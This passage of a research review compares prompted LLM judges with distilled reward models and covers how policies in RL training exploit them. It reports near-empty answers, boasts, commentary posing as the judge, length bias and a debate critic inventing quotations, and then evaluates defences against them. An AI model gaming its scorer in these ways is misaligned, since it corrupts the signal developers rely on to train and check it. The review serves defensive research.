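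| 1.5B and 3B | Much higher | 0.83 and 0.82 |
| 7B and 14B | Low again (12.6% for 7B) | 0.80 and 0.88 |
| 32B and 72B | High again (66.8% for 72B) | 0.88 and 0.88 |

The smallest model's low exploitation rate means little because its verdicts on real attempts were barely better than chance. Among usable judges, those with 7 or 14 billion parameters were the safest. The 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter models agreed with people equally often, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal that the larger one was easier to exploit.

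Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges are the most likely to solve the problem themselves and credit the policy with the result. They saw Claude 4 do this occasionally, but rarely saw it in other models. As partial support, they cite the drop in Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate when the prompt left out the question.

That test doesn't show that the problem is specific to large judges, because leaving out the question helped Qwen2.5-7B too. Its rate fell from 12.8% to 0.7% on grade-school math and from 15.2% to 2.3% on the general questions in NaturalReasoning, where the larger model improved much less. Claude 4's results also fit the explanation poorly, as Llama 3 70B's did, because Claude 4 accepted more empty answers on competition problems than on grade-school ones.

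The link with size is also weak outside the Qwen2.5 family. Llama 3 accepted 76.9% of near-empty answers at 8 billion parameters and 80.6% at 70 billion. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 meaningless strings on a newer 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which accepted essentially one. A trained judge with 0.5 billion parameters accepted almost none. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, size alone doesn't make a judge easy to fool, since Qwen2.5-72B rejected nearly all the fake answers in Huang and colleagues' tests, where it had a different prompt.

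Solving the problem can also protect a judge, depending on what it does with its solution. If it compares its own answer with the reference, the policy's answer plays no part in the verdict, and a more capable judge will accept more empty answers. If it compares its own answer with the policy's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. For an idealized judge, the two cases look like this:

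| Share of problems the judge can solve | Empty answers accepted if it compares its solution with the reference | Wrong answers accepted if it compares its solution with the policy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | At most 70% |
| 90% | 90% | At most 10% |

Zhou tested the second case on grade-school math, without reference answers. The judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so it would have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers if it had worked independently. When the prompt only told it to recompute the solution, it accepted 71.9% of them, so the policy's answer was influencing its calculation. When the judge had to commit to an answer before using the policy's, it accepted 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still visible.

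A more capable judge has a lower ceiling on its errors under this method, so extra capability helps if the judge reaches its answer independently. But the method needs an answer that can be matched exactly. It doesn't suit summaries of Reddit posts, for example, because a policy's summary can differ from the judge's and still be good.

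## Which changes to training slow exploitation down?

A developer who can't get a better judge can still make the existing scorer harder to exploit. Options include training the scorer on text that fooled it, showing it an opponent's criticism, varying what it grades, and limiting how far the policy moves. Most of these suit one kind of scorer better than the other, and researchers have tested two of them only on fixed examples, with no policy in training.

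### Training a judge on text that fools it

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix the weakness that had caused their own training run to collapse, in which the policy wrote only openers such as "Solution". They started with the 160,000 verdicts used to train Multi-sub RM, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. They drew 20,000 of these examples, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each question, and kept only the first sentence, such as a statement that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They labeled all these sentences as wrong answers, made sure that none matched the ten strings they used for testing, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set to produce Master-RM.

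| Judge (7 billion parameters) | Near-empty answers accepted | Highest rate for any string on any set | Agreement with people (kappa) | Accuracy on VerifyBench's hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| Master-RM | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |

Most of the drop in the average came from ordinary fine-tuning. The fragments mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The fragments didn't make the judge too strict, since its agreement with people on real attempts barely changed.

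This remedy turns a prompted judge into a trained one. The developer has to collect labels and fine-tune a model, and the new judge has learned one task, comparing an answer with a reference. Fine-tuning alone doesn't protect a judge, since Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier accepted more fake answers than the model it was fine-tuned from.

The tests of Master-RM used fixed strings, so they don't show how long it would resist exploitation by a policy in training. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, blocking the trick that worked delayed exploitation by at most 20 steps. Master-RM should help more than blocking one string, because it rejects a class of openers. But Zhao and colleagues note that they didn't cover phrases from the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the work.

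### An opposing critic

Kenton and colleagues kept the judge's weights fixed and gave it more to read. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two thirds of the competition-style math problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the debate version, one policy plays both "Alice", who solves the problem, and "Bob", who reads the solution and writes a critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favor, and Bob's reward is the rest. After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first response, so the critic adds no computation when people use the model.

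A critic can reverse which solution training favors. Suppose, as an invented example, that a solution's reward is its share of eight votes. Without a critic, a confident wrong solution wins seven votes and a plain correct one wins six, so the rewards are 0.88 and 0.75 and training favors the wrong solution. If the critic finds the false step, the wrong solution's votes might fall to two, while the critic's objections to the correct solution lower its votes to five. The rewards become 0.25 and 0.63, and training favors the correct solution.

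Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has a higher peak than the judge alone, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

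The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy and the correlation between verdicts and truth both fell steadily. The policy learned to insert commentary that posed as the judge or as Bob. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, accuracy held near its peak, and Alice's solutions didn't show these tricks, although they still took shortcuts. That stability matters more than the two extra points to a developer who has no answer key to show when to stop training.

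The lower learning rate in the debate runs probably doesn't explain the stable verdicts, because the verdicts stayed stable even after the debate policy passed the baseline's best accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which sped up exploitation. Adding a critic helped, and letting Alice answer the critique helped more, bringing accuracy close to what the ordinary judge had achieved with a critic. Alice's reply had added nothing with the ordinary judge, so an extra round seems most useful when the judge can't work out the answer itself. But the arguments became less honest. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations.

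### Why critiques needed a word limit

A critic trains against the same flawed judge, so it can learn to exploit the judge too. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in early runs without a length limit. Bob's critiques grew much longer, and the judge, which was biased toward long text, sided with him on almost every problem. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, every solution gets about the same low score, and the scores no longer favor correct solutions.

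They fixed this by penalizing critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, while leaving Bob's hidden reasoning unlimited. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits, though at 150 words Bob used more bold text and sometimes dominated. The drawback of a limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier math problems and found that the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

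Simpler changes to the same setup did not slow exploitation. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it graded one. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner. In preliminary runs, a critic with fixed weights did no better than no critic, so Bob apparently has to train alongside Alice.

Debate is a remedy for prompted judges because it needs a scorer that can follow an argument. A distilled reward model is trained to score answers, but not to judge how much a critique should lower an answer's score.

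### Grading on part of the rubric

A judge that grades with a rubric applies the same criteria at every step, and many of them are generic. A policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the answer contains. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make such tricks less dependable by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each step:

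R = Σ mⱼwⱼgⱼ / Σ mⱼwⱼ

This is the earlier rubric formula, with weights wⱼ and verdicts gⱼ, and a new term mⱼ, which is 1 if criterion j counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. All answers in a group are scored on the same selected criteria, since GRPO couldn't otherwise compare their scores.

Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria and a template satisfies only "well-organized". With the full rubric, the template gains 0.1 at every step. If a random half of the criteria is left out at each step, it gains 0.2 on about half the steps and nothing on the others. The average is still 0.1, but the reward is noisy. An answer that meets five more criteria than its rivals still gains something at almost every step. Yang and colleagues suggest that the noise slows tricks that depend on one criterion more than it slows broad improvement, but they offer this only as an intuition.

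They trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, supplied the gold reward on separate benchmarks. The table shows the average gold score, in percent, over steps 400 to 600, after most of the exploitation had begun.

| Policy size | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half left out | Science, full rubric | Science, half left out |
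|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 8B | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

The seven-point gain for the largest policy on science is the most convincing. The medical gains could be chance. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria left out, and the second time it scored 23.1, no better than with the full rubric. Nearly all the other results come from single runs.

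Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. On science, the largest policy's gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared to 21.5 under the full rubric. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, probably because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good.

Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If three criteria restate one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points at every policy size in both subjects.

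The method adds almost no compute, because the judge still grades every criterion in one call and the developer changes only how to combine the marks. It works only for scorers that grade against a list of criteria, which usually means a prompted judge, and it can't supply a criterion missing from the rubric.

### Editing a reward model's last layer

Developers can repair a distilled reward model by editing its weights directly. Liu and colleagues, who built the RewardHackBench test of well-written but flawed answers, also propose a repair called HARVE. It relies on the last step of scoring being simple. The model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers h, and its final layer, the reward head, multiplies them by a list of weights w:

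score = w · h

HARVE starts with pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed answer. For each kind of flaw, it averages the difference in h between the flawed and the good answers, which gives a direction. It then subtracts the part of w that lies along these directions:

new w = w − α · (part of w along the flaw directions)

The number α sets the strength of the edit. In an invented example where w and h each have only two numbers, w is (2, 1), a good answer has h = (3, 1) and a flawed one has h = (2, 4). The good answer scores 7 and the flawed one scores 8. Subtracting the good answer's h from the flawed one's gives (−1, 3), and the part of w in that direction is (−0.1, 0.3). Setting α = 1 removes that part completely, which changes the weights to (2.1, 0.7), and both answers score 7. With α = 1.25, the weights are (2.125, 0.625), and the good answer scores 7 while the flawed one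 scores 6.75. Complete removal produces only a tie in this example, which may be why the best strengths for the eight reward models ranged from 1.1 to 2.5.

Liu and colleagues report that the edit raised the good answer's win rate by 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of flaw it targeted, though their results for the individual models average nearer 24. Fine-tuning on the same examples raised it much less. With the edit, GRM, the model that had often preferred answers without caveats, improved from 65% to 90% on the group of flaws that includes missing caveats. Liu and colleagues write that all eight models also improved on the flaws the edit didn't target, but their table shows small losses for three.

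HARVE needs a few dozen example pairs for each flaw and access to the model's weights. It requires no retraining and doesn't slow down scoring. It has corrected known mistakes, but Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy against an edited model, so it hasn't yet been shown to delay exploitation.

### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

Retraining addresses the staleness problem directly by adding the policy's recent answers to the reward model's training data. *DeepSeekMath* and Bai and colleagues' work on mixed training data used this method earlier. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied several rounds of retraining, each with updated labels. Overoptimization tended to decrease as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but each round helped less. Restarting the policy from its original weights was safest, though it limited how far optimization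 could go. Policies that continued from a later checkpoint often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

A single round can achieve very little. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to reply to counseling patients. The reward model was trained on psychologists' judgments rather than a model's, but it was otherwise the same kind of scorer as a distilled reward model. During the policy's training, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The policy's score on a benchmark of counseling conversations peaked at 3.69, then averaged 3.39 over steps 150 to 200.

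The researchers collected about 15,000 pairs of answers written during training. In each pair, one answer had at least one known bad habit and the other had none. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples and retrained the reward model. Its static accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly through habits that the first policy hadn't developed.

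The way the pairs were chosen may explain part of the failure. Each preferred answer had to score in the old reward model's top quarter, so the new model could inherit any of the old model's biases that weren't on the list. Fresh judgments from psychologists might have worked better, but would have cost more.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with a method called Dynalize, which adds penalties while training continues. Every five steps, a large model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and can describe one new habit that the reward model seems to favor. A smaller prompted judge then checks every answer for all the habits on the list:

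reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of habits found

With the penalties, the counseling policy peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 over the same late steps. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the benchmark, which could have favored this method. But the penalties also led to higher scores when Kimi K3 graded the conversations, with a late average of 4.05, compared with 3.59 for the reward model alone. In a second experiment, on short stories, the final benchmark score was 54.8 with the reward model alone and 60.5 with penalties.

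Dynalize reacts only after a habit has appeared in several answers, so it can't prevent the first exploitation. It also requires a judge to read every answer, which removes much of the advantage of using a distilled reward model. That judge could have flaws of its own, but it only looks for specific habits, which is a narrower task than grading.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty works with any scorer, because it looks only at the policy:

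reward = score − β · log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) )

A larger KL coefficient β penalizes the policy more for writing answers that the starting policy was unlikely to write. This should slow exploitation most with a distilled reward model, because its scores are most reliable near the answers it was trained on.

However, the penalty measures distance from the starting policy, and a trick can be very close to ordinary writing. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's summaries contain a boast. Putting a boast in every summary adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the distance. With β at 0.05, the added penalty is 0.23 points, so a boast that raises the score by four points still increases the total reward. A real improvement that changes most of the sentences could incur a much larger penalty.

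Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty with both kinds of scorer. When the scorer was the reward model, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and also judged how often the policy's answers beat reference answers. When the scorer was the prompted judge or a rule that checked answers against the correct one, they measured the policy's accuracy on grade-school math. All figures are percentages.

| Safeguard | Reward model, 3B policy: win rate | Prompted judge, 1.5B policy: accuracy | Prompted judge, 0.5B policy: accuracy | Answer-checking rule, 0.5B policy: accuracy |
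|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.3 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| None | 44.2 | 1.9 | 20.7 | 52.1 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 55.5 | 24.2 | 44.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2 | 67.8 | 41.0 | 56.2 |

The KL penalty prevented the collapse of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy but hardly helped the smaller one. When the reward was reliable, the penalty reduced the smaller policy's accuracy by about eight points and the larger policy's by only half a point (last column).

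The penalty can also fail outright. Liu and colleagues trained policies against their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge at four penalty strengths up to 0.1, and the policies exploited the judge in much the same way each time. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did no better than stopping early. Together, these results suggest that developers shouldn't rely on a penalty alone.

Gradient regularization, the last row of the table, penalizes the squared length of the gradient, which measures how strongly the average score responds to small changes in the policy's weights. The idea is that undeserved high scores often depend on exact wording, so they form narrow peaks, while good answers still score well after small changes. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs, the gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit its judge. The method lengthened each weight update from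 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the answers takes more than seven seconds. It might not help against a bias that affects a wide range of answers, such as a steady preference for longer ones, because that bias needn't create a narrow peak.

### Which scorer the remedies help more

The evidence slightly favors prompted judges. A prompted judge can read a critic's objections or grade on a changing set of criteria without retraining, and both changes slowed the loss of quality in training runs. For distilled reward models, HARVE has not been tested in training runs, and the exploitation shifted to new habits after one round of retraining. Dynalize worked, but only by adding a prompted judge to every step.

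Of the experiments here, only Ackermann and colleagues' applied the same remedies to both scorers. Results improved with both, and the prompted judge appeared to gain more. But that judge was a small model, and the policy trained against it had collapsed without a safeguard. The two gains also can't be compared, because one was measured as a win rate and the other as accuracy in math. To find out whether a remedy changes which scorer fails first, researchers would have to apply it to a judge and to a reward model distilled from that judge.

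## Does a judge's broader competence outweigh its weakness to adversarial text?

A prompted judge can draw on everything a general language model has learned, so it may grade unfamiliar answers more accurately than a distilled reward model. This could offset its weakness to near-empty answers, boasts and invented context. Judges do generalize better in several tests, but much of the advantage comes from trained judges rather than prompted ones. Accuracy on ordinary text also doesn't reliably predict how well a scorer holds up once a policy optimizes against it.

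### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of scorers that all started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first experiment, the trained scorers learned from UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs of answers to general requests. On held-out pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model chose the better answer 73–74% of the time, and the prompted judge did so 68% of the time. On RewardBench, a public test that covers chat, reasoning and safety, the prompted judge scored 77.8%. A judge trained to give verdicts without reasoning scored 78.9%, ahead of the reward model, and one trained to reason first scored 81.9%.

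The prompted judge's competence mattered more when the training data were narrower. After training on mathematics, code and logic, the reward model judged about 94% of held-out pairs correctly but did worse than guessing on RewardBench's reasoning questions. The prompted judge scored 76.6% on those questions, and the trained reasoning judge scored 87.2%. Outside reasoning, the prompted judge scored highest, at 78.0%.

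A score below 50% means that the reward model usually preferred the wrong solution, and the test's design may have contributed to this. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that people wrote RewardBench's correct math solutions, which are short, while a version of GPT-4 without alignment training wrote the wrong ones, which are longer. A reward model that favored long solutions would get most of these pairs wrong.

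In more recent results, the judge's advantage is mainly in mathematics and code. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 human comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference* and trained both a Bradley–Terry reward model and a reasoning judge on them. They tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and varies their length and formatting. The table shows the percentage of pairs each scorer got right.

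| RM-Bench pairs | Reward model | Trained reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.5 | 82.7 |
| Mathematics | 82.7 | 91.4 |
| Code | 66.1 | 75.0 |
| Chat | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Safety | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| Wrong answer is longer or has more formatting | 71.9 | 71.2 |

The judge was no better than the reward model at resisting length and formatting, which policies can easily exploit. Its lead in mathematics may also be partly due to its base model, which had 49 billion parameters and was already trained to reason. The reward model started from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model.

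Neither experiment compares a prompted judge with a reward model distilled from it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) make that comparison on fixed tests in *RM-Distiller*. They had GPT-4o label pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the labels. In RM-Bench, length and formatting favor the correct answer in "easy" pairs and the wrong answer in "hard" pairs.

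| Scorer | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.4 | 83.8 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 57.3 | 69.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary distillation | 70.3 | 91.9 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, improved distillation | 79.5 | 86.4 | 32.2 |

Ordinary distillation made the small model more accurate overall but far more dependent on style. The distilled model beat GPT-4o on easy pairs but got 86% of hard pairs wrong. Its training pairs came from four models of differing quality, so the better answer often looked better too. In the improved method, GPT-4o makes the smallest edit that repairs a poor answer, so the two answers differ in little except correctness. For example, it changes `L[0]` to `L[-1]` in an answer about the last item of a Python list.

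GPT-4o scored much higher than its smaller distilled copy on hard pairs, in part because of its size, but its score of 48.2% was no better than guessing. On IFBench, which tests whether scorers detect when an answer breaks an instruction, the improved reward model beat GPT-4o by 57.9% to 50.8%. Prompted judges are therefore not always more broadly competent than distilled reward models.

### Ordinary text and text selected for its score

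The unfamiliar text in these tests comes from people or models that produced it without aiming for a high score. Optimization selects text because the scorer rates it highly, so it picks out the scorer's largest mistakes, even rare ones.

Suppose a scorer ranks ordinary answers well, but one answer in 1,000 is worthless and gets an enormous score. Such answers appear in about 0.2% of random pairs, so they can lower the scorer's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If a policy writes four answers and keeps the top-scoring one, it will choose a worthless answer about 0.4% of the time. If it writes 1,000, it will do so 63% of the time. A second scorer that never makes this mistake could be much safer to optimize against, even if it is right on 10% fewer ordinary pairs.

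This is why Qwen2.5-72B could agree closely with people on real attempts and still accept most of Zhao and colleagues' near-empty answers. Broad training may reduce a judge's errors on ordinary legal questions or short stories without fixing the error that a policy eventually learns to exploit.

### Can a fixed test predict overoptimization?

Kim and colleagues tested whether a better choice of test pairs could reveal this weakness in advance. They studied 14 existing reward models on high-school math problems. For each problem, a policy wrote 1,024 answers, and each reward model selected the best of increasingly large samples. The researchers plotted the reward model's score and the gold reward against the square root of KL, then calculated

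γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold curve

If the area under the gold curve is 20 and the gap between the curves covers 5, γ is 0.25. A higher γ means the proxy departs further from gold. Measuring γ took more than 500,000 model calls per reward model, so a test that could predict it with fewer calls would be useful.

Kim and colleagues tried 16 designs for such a test. The table shows r², the share of the variation in γ that test accuracy explained, when the gold reward was whether the answer was correct.

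| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r², math-trained policy | r², general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 without alignment training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One from GPT-4o in three styles | One from GPT-4o in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

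RewardBench uses the first design for mathematics, so the reasoning scores in Mahan and colleagues' comparison may have almost no bearing on overoptimization. The second follows RM-Bench, so the results on hard pairs are more informative but still limited. Answers from many models worked best, probably because they expose a wider range of mistakes.

The best designs don't show which scorer to use. Kim and colleagues tested no prompted judges, and their best-of-n samples reached only about 5.9 nats, far less optimization than many reinforcement learning runs apply. A test that fits γ more closely can also be worse at predicting accuracy after reinforcement learning. One design had an r² near 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with that accuracy, while another had a lower fit with γ but reached more than 0.83 with accuracy.

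*HelpSteer3-Preference* shows that a reward model's 12-point lead on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that a policy trained against it will score higher. A reward model trained on the paper's multilingual data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, and an older one scored 70.7%. But on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the policy trained against the newer model scored 69.8%, and the one trained against the older model scored 80.7%. The training prompts also differed, and the benchmark's grader may score longer answers higher, so the reversal doesn't prove that the older reward model was better.

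### A high peak or a flat curve

A scorer that a policy exploits badly can still be the better choice if training stops early enough. In this invented example, quality is the percentage of answers an expert reader would accept.

| Training step | Steep scorer | Flat scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 62 | 55 |
| 200 | 70 | 59 |
| 300 | 64 | 62 |
| 400 | 52 | 63 |
| 500 | 40 | 62 |
| 600 | 30 | 61 |

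A developer who can see both peaks should use the steep scorer and stop at step 200, for a quality of 70 instead of 63. One who trains to step 600 without checking should use the flat scorer, for 61 instead of 30. Now suppose the developer usually recognizes the peak but otherwise trains to the end. If p is the chance of recognizing it, the steep scorer is better on average when

70p + 30(1 − p) > 63p + 61(1 − p)

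which requires p to be above about 82%. The possible loss is so much larger than the possible gain that the developer has to be fairly reliable.

Detecting the peak takes many expert ratings. With 200 at each checkpoint, the drop from 70 to 64 is only 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000, it is 2.9 times the standard error. The developer could also stop early without checking for the peak. At step 100 the steep scorer still leads, by 62 to 55, so the flat scorer is safer only for long runs. But to stop early, the developer would need to know roughly where the peak lies, and in Wang's repeated runs with the same judge and policy, exploitation began at very different steps.

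Holding the policy close to its starting point also limits how much it improves. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* varied the strength of this constraint in online DPO. The policy's peak rating from the gold judge was 357 under the tightest constraint and 1,122 under the loosest. Loosening the constraint had not yet lowered the gold rating in those runs, but they were short.

A flat curve also doesn't necessarily mean that the scorer is trustworthy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that gold reward rises slowly if a scorer gives the initial policy's answers nearly equal scores, even when it ranks them accurately. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should reduce this effect. The proof also implies that the best scorer can differ between policies, because one that separates a weak policy's answers may barely separate a strong policy's.

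Some of the prompted judges in earlier experiments led to complete collapses, so real scorers don't divide neatly into steep reward models and flat judges.

### How cost changes the choice

A judge may write hundreds of tokens before its verdict, while a reward model does the equivalent of generating one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues say reasoning judges use more than 100 times as much compute per score and call them much less practical for reinforcement learning. A judge that gives only a verdict avoids most of this extra compute but can lose much of its competence. In Mahan and colleagues' tests, the prompted judge's accuracy on UltraFeedback fell from 68% to 52%, barely above guessing, when it didn't reason first.

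The factor of 100 applies only to scoring, and the policy also uses compute to write each answer and learn from it. If writing and learning take 1 unit of compute per answer, and scoring takes 1 unit with a reasoning judge or 0.01 with a reward model, the totals are 2 and 1.01. The same compute then covers about half as many answers with the judge. It is plausible that the judge takes as much compute as the policy, since Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to host a reasoning judge as to train the policy.

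How much the judge loses by scoring half as many answers depends on the curve. If the judge is the flat scorer in the example and the money runs out at step 300, quality is 62, just below its peak. The same money could fund 600 steps with the steep reward model, but the policy would get worse after step 200. On a smaller budget, enough for 100 steps with the judge or 200 with the reward model, quality reaches 55 with the judge and 70 with the reward model. Cheap scoring is most valuable before the peak, and the savings could also pay for the expert ratings needed to find the peak.

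Distillation can also make a better judge affordable. Scoring every answer with a prompted judge takes 256,000 judgments in a run with 500 steps and 512 answers per step. Labeling 20,000 pairs in both orders to train a reward model takes 40,000, so the same money would pay for a judge that costs about six times as much per call. Spending it on more labels would help less. Under the scaling law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, doubling the labels from 20,000 to 40,000 raises the attainable gain by at most about 3.5%.

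### Mathematics with reference answers

Reference answers let a developer measure accuracy at every checkpoint, so peak accuracy matters more than how slowly accuracy declines afterward. The strongest argument for a judge is its reasoning ability. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), generative models were right on over 90% of math-reasoning comparisons, while most reward models that output a single number were right on around 70%. This ability is most useful when the developer wants to grade the working as well as the final answer.

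The case for a trained scorer is stronger if only the final answer counts. Comparing an answer with a reference takes little broad knowledge, and Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier without reasoning was not exploited in its one training run. Researchers still need to repeat that run and to compare a prompted judge with a reward model distilled from it when both see the reference answer.

### Open-ended writing

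Writing has no answer key, which favors a scorer that is exploited slowly under optimization. Scoring it also requires taste, and the evidence that judges have it is mixed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested scorers on texts with no objective differences in quality. Reward models that output a single number chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time, while judges trained to reason chose it 81.8% of the time. General models that reasoned did no better than models trained for the task, so this result supports training more than prompting.

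*LitBench* (2025) strengthens the case for distillation. It trained Bradley–Terry reward models and judges on pairs of stories, and both outperformed prompted judges, according to *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. A reward model trained on examples may learn aspects of readers' taste that no instruction captures, but it may also misidentify what made those stories popular.

Average accuracy can hide a weakness that a policy would exploit. In *Beyond Correctness*, accuracy for individual models ranged from 18.2% to 92% depending on the genre. A policy trained on several genres could improve in most of them while learning to write badly in the one its scorer misjudges. If a reader notices this, a prompted judge is easier to correct than a distilled reward model. The evidence still lacks a run in which people, instead of another model, rate both policies' writing at regular checkpoints.

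### Prompts that change during training

A prompted judge's competence should help most when a developer starts with everyday requests and later adds legal questions or another language, because the judge has no set of labeled answers to become outdated. A distilled reward model risks failing on these new requests, as Mahan and colleagues' reward model did outside the data it was trained on.

Earlier tests of a scorer also become less useful when the prompts change. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, accuracy on math prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well best-of-n sampling worked on math, while accuracy on chat prompts had a correlation of only 0.29. With reinforcement learning, even the correlation between accuracy on math prompts and the result on math was 0.15. A developer can't assume that a judge that scored well on the old prompts will resist exploitation on the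 new ones.

The best argument for distilled reward models is that developers can replace them quickly. With only 1,000 instructions, Zhou, Huang and colleagues' improved method produced a reward model that scored 76.1% on RewardBench, compared with 50.3% for ordinary distillation. With 10,000 Arabic instructions, the method produced a model that scored 85.4% on Arabic preferences, compared with 83.2% for the best of the larger general reward models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes adapting the reward model during training, using information from the policy's internal states. To illustrate the problem it addresses, the paper describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies.

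Given these results, a prompted judge is the safer choice for sudden, unplanned changes, and a new reward model is reasonable when the developer knows what change to expect. Neither choice has been tested directly by switching the prompts partway through training and tracking gold reward under a judge, an old reward model distilled from it, and a newly distilled one.
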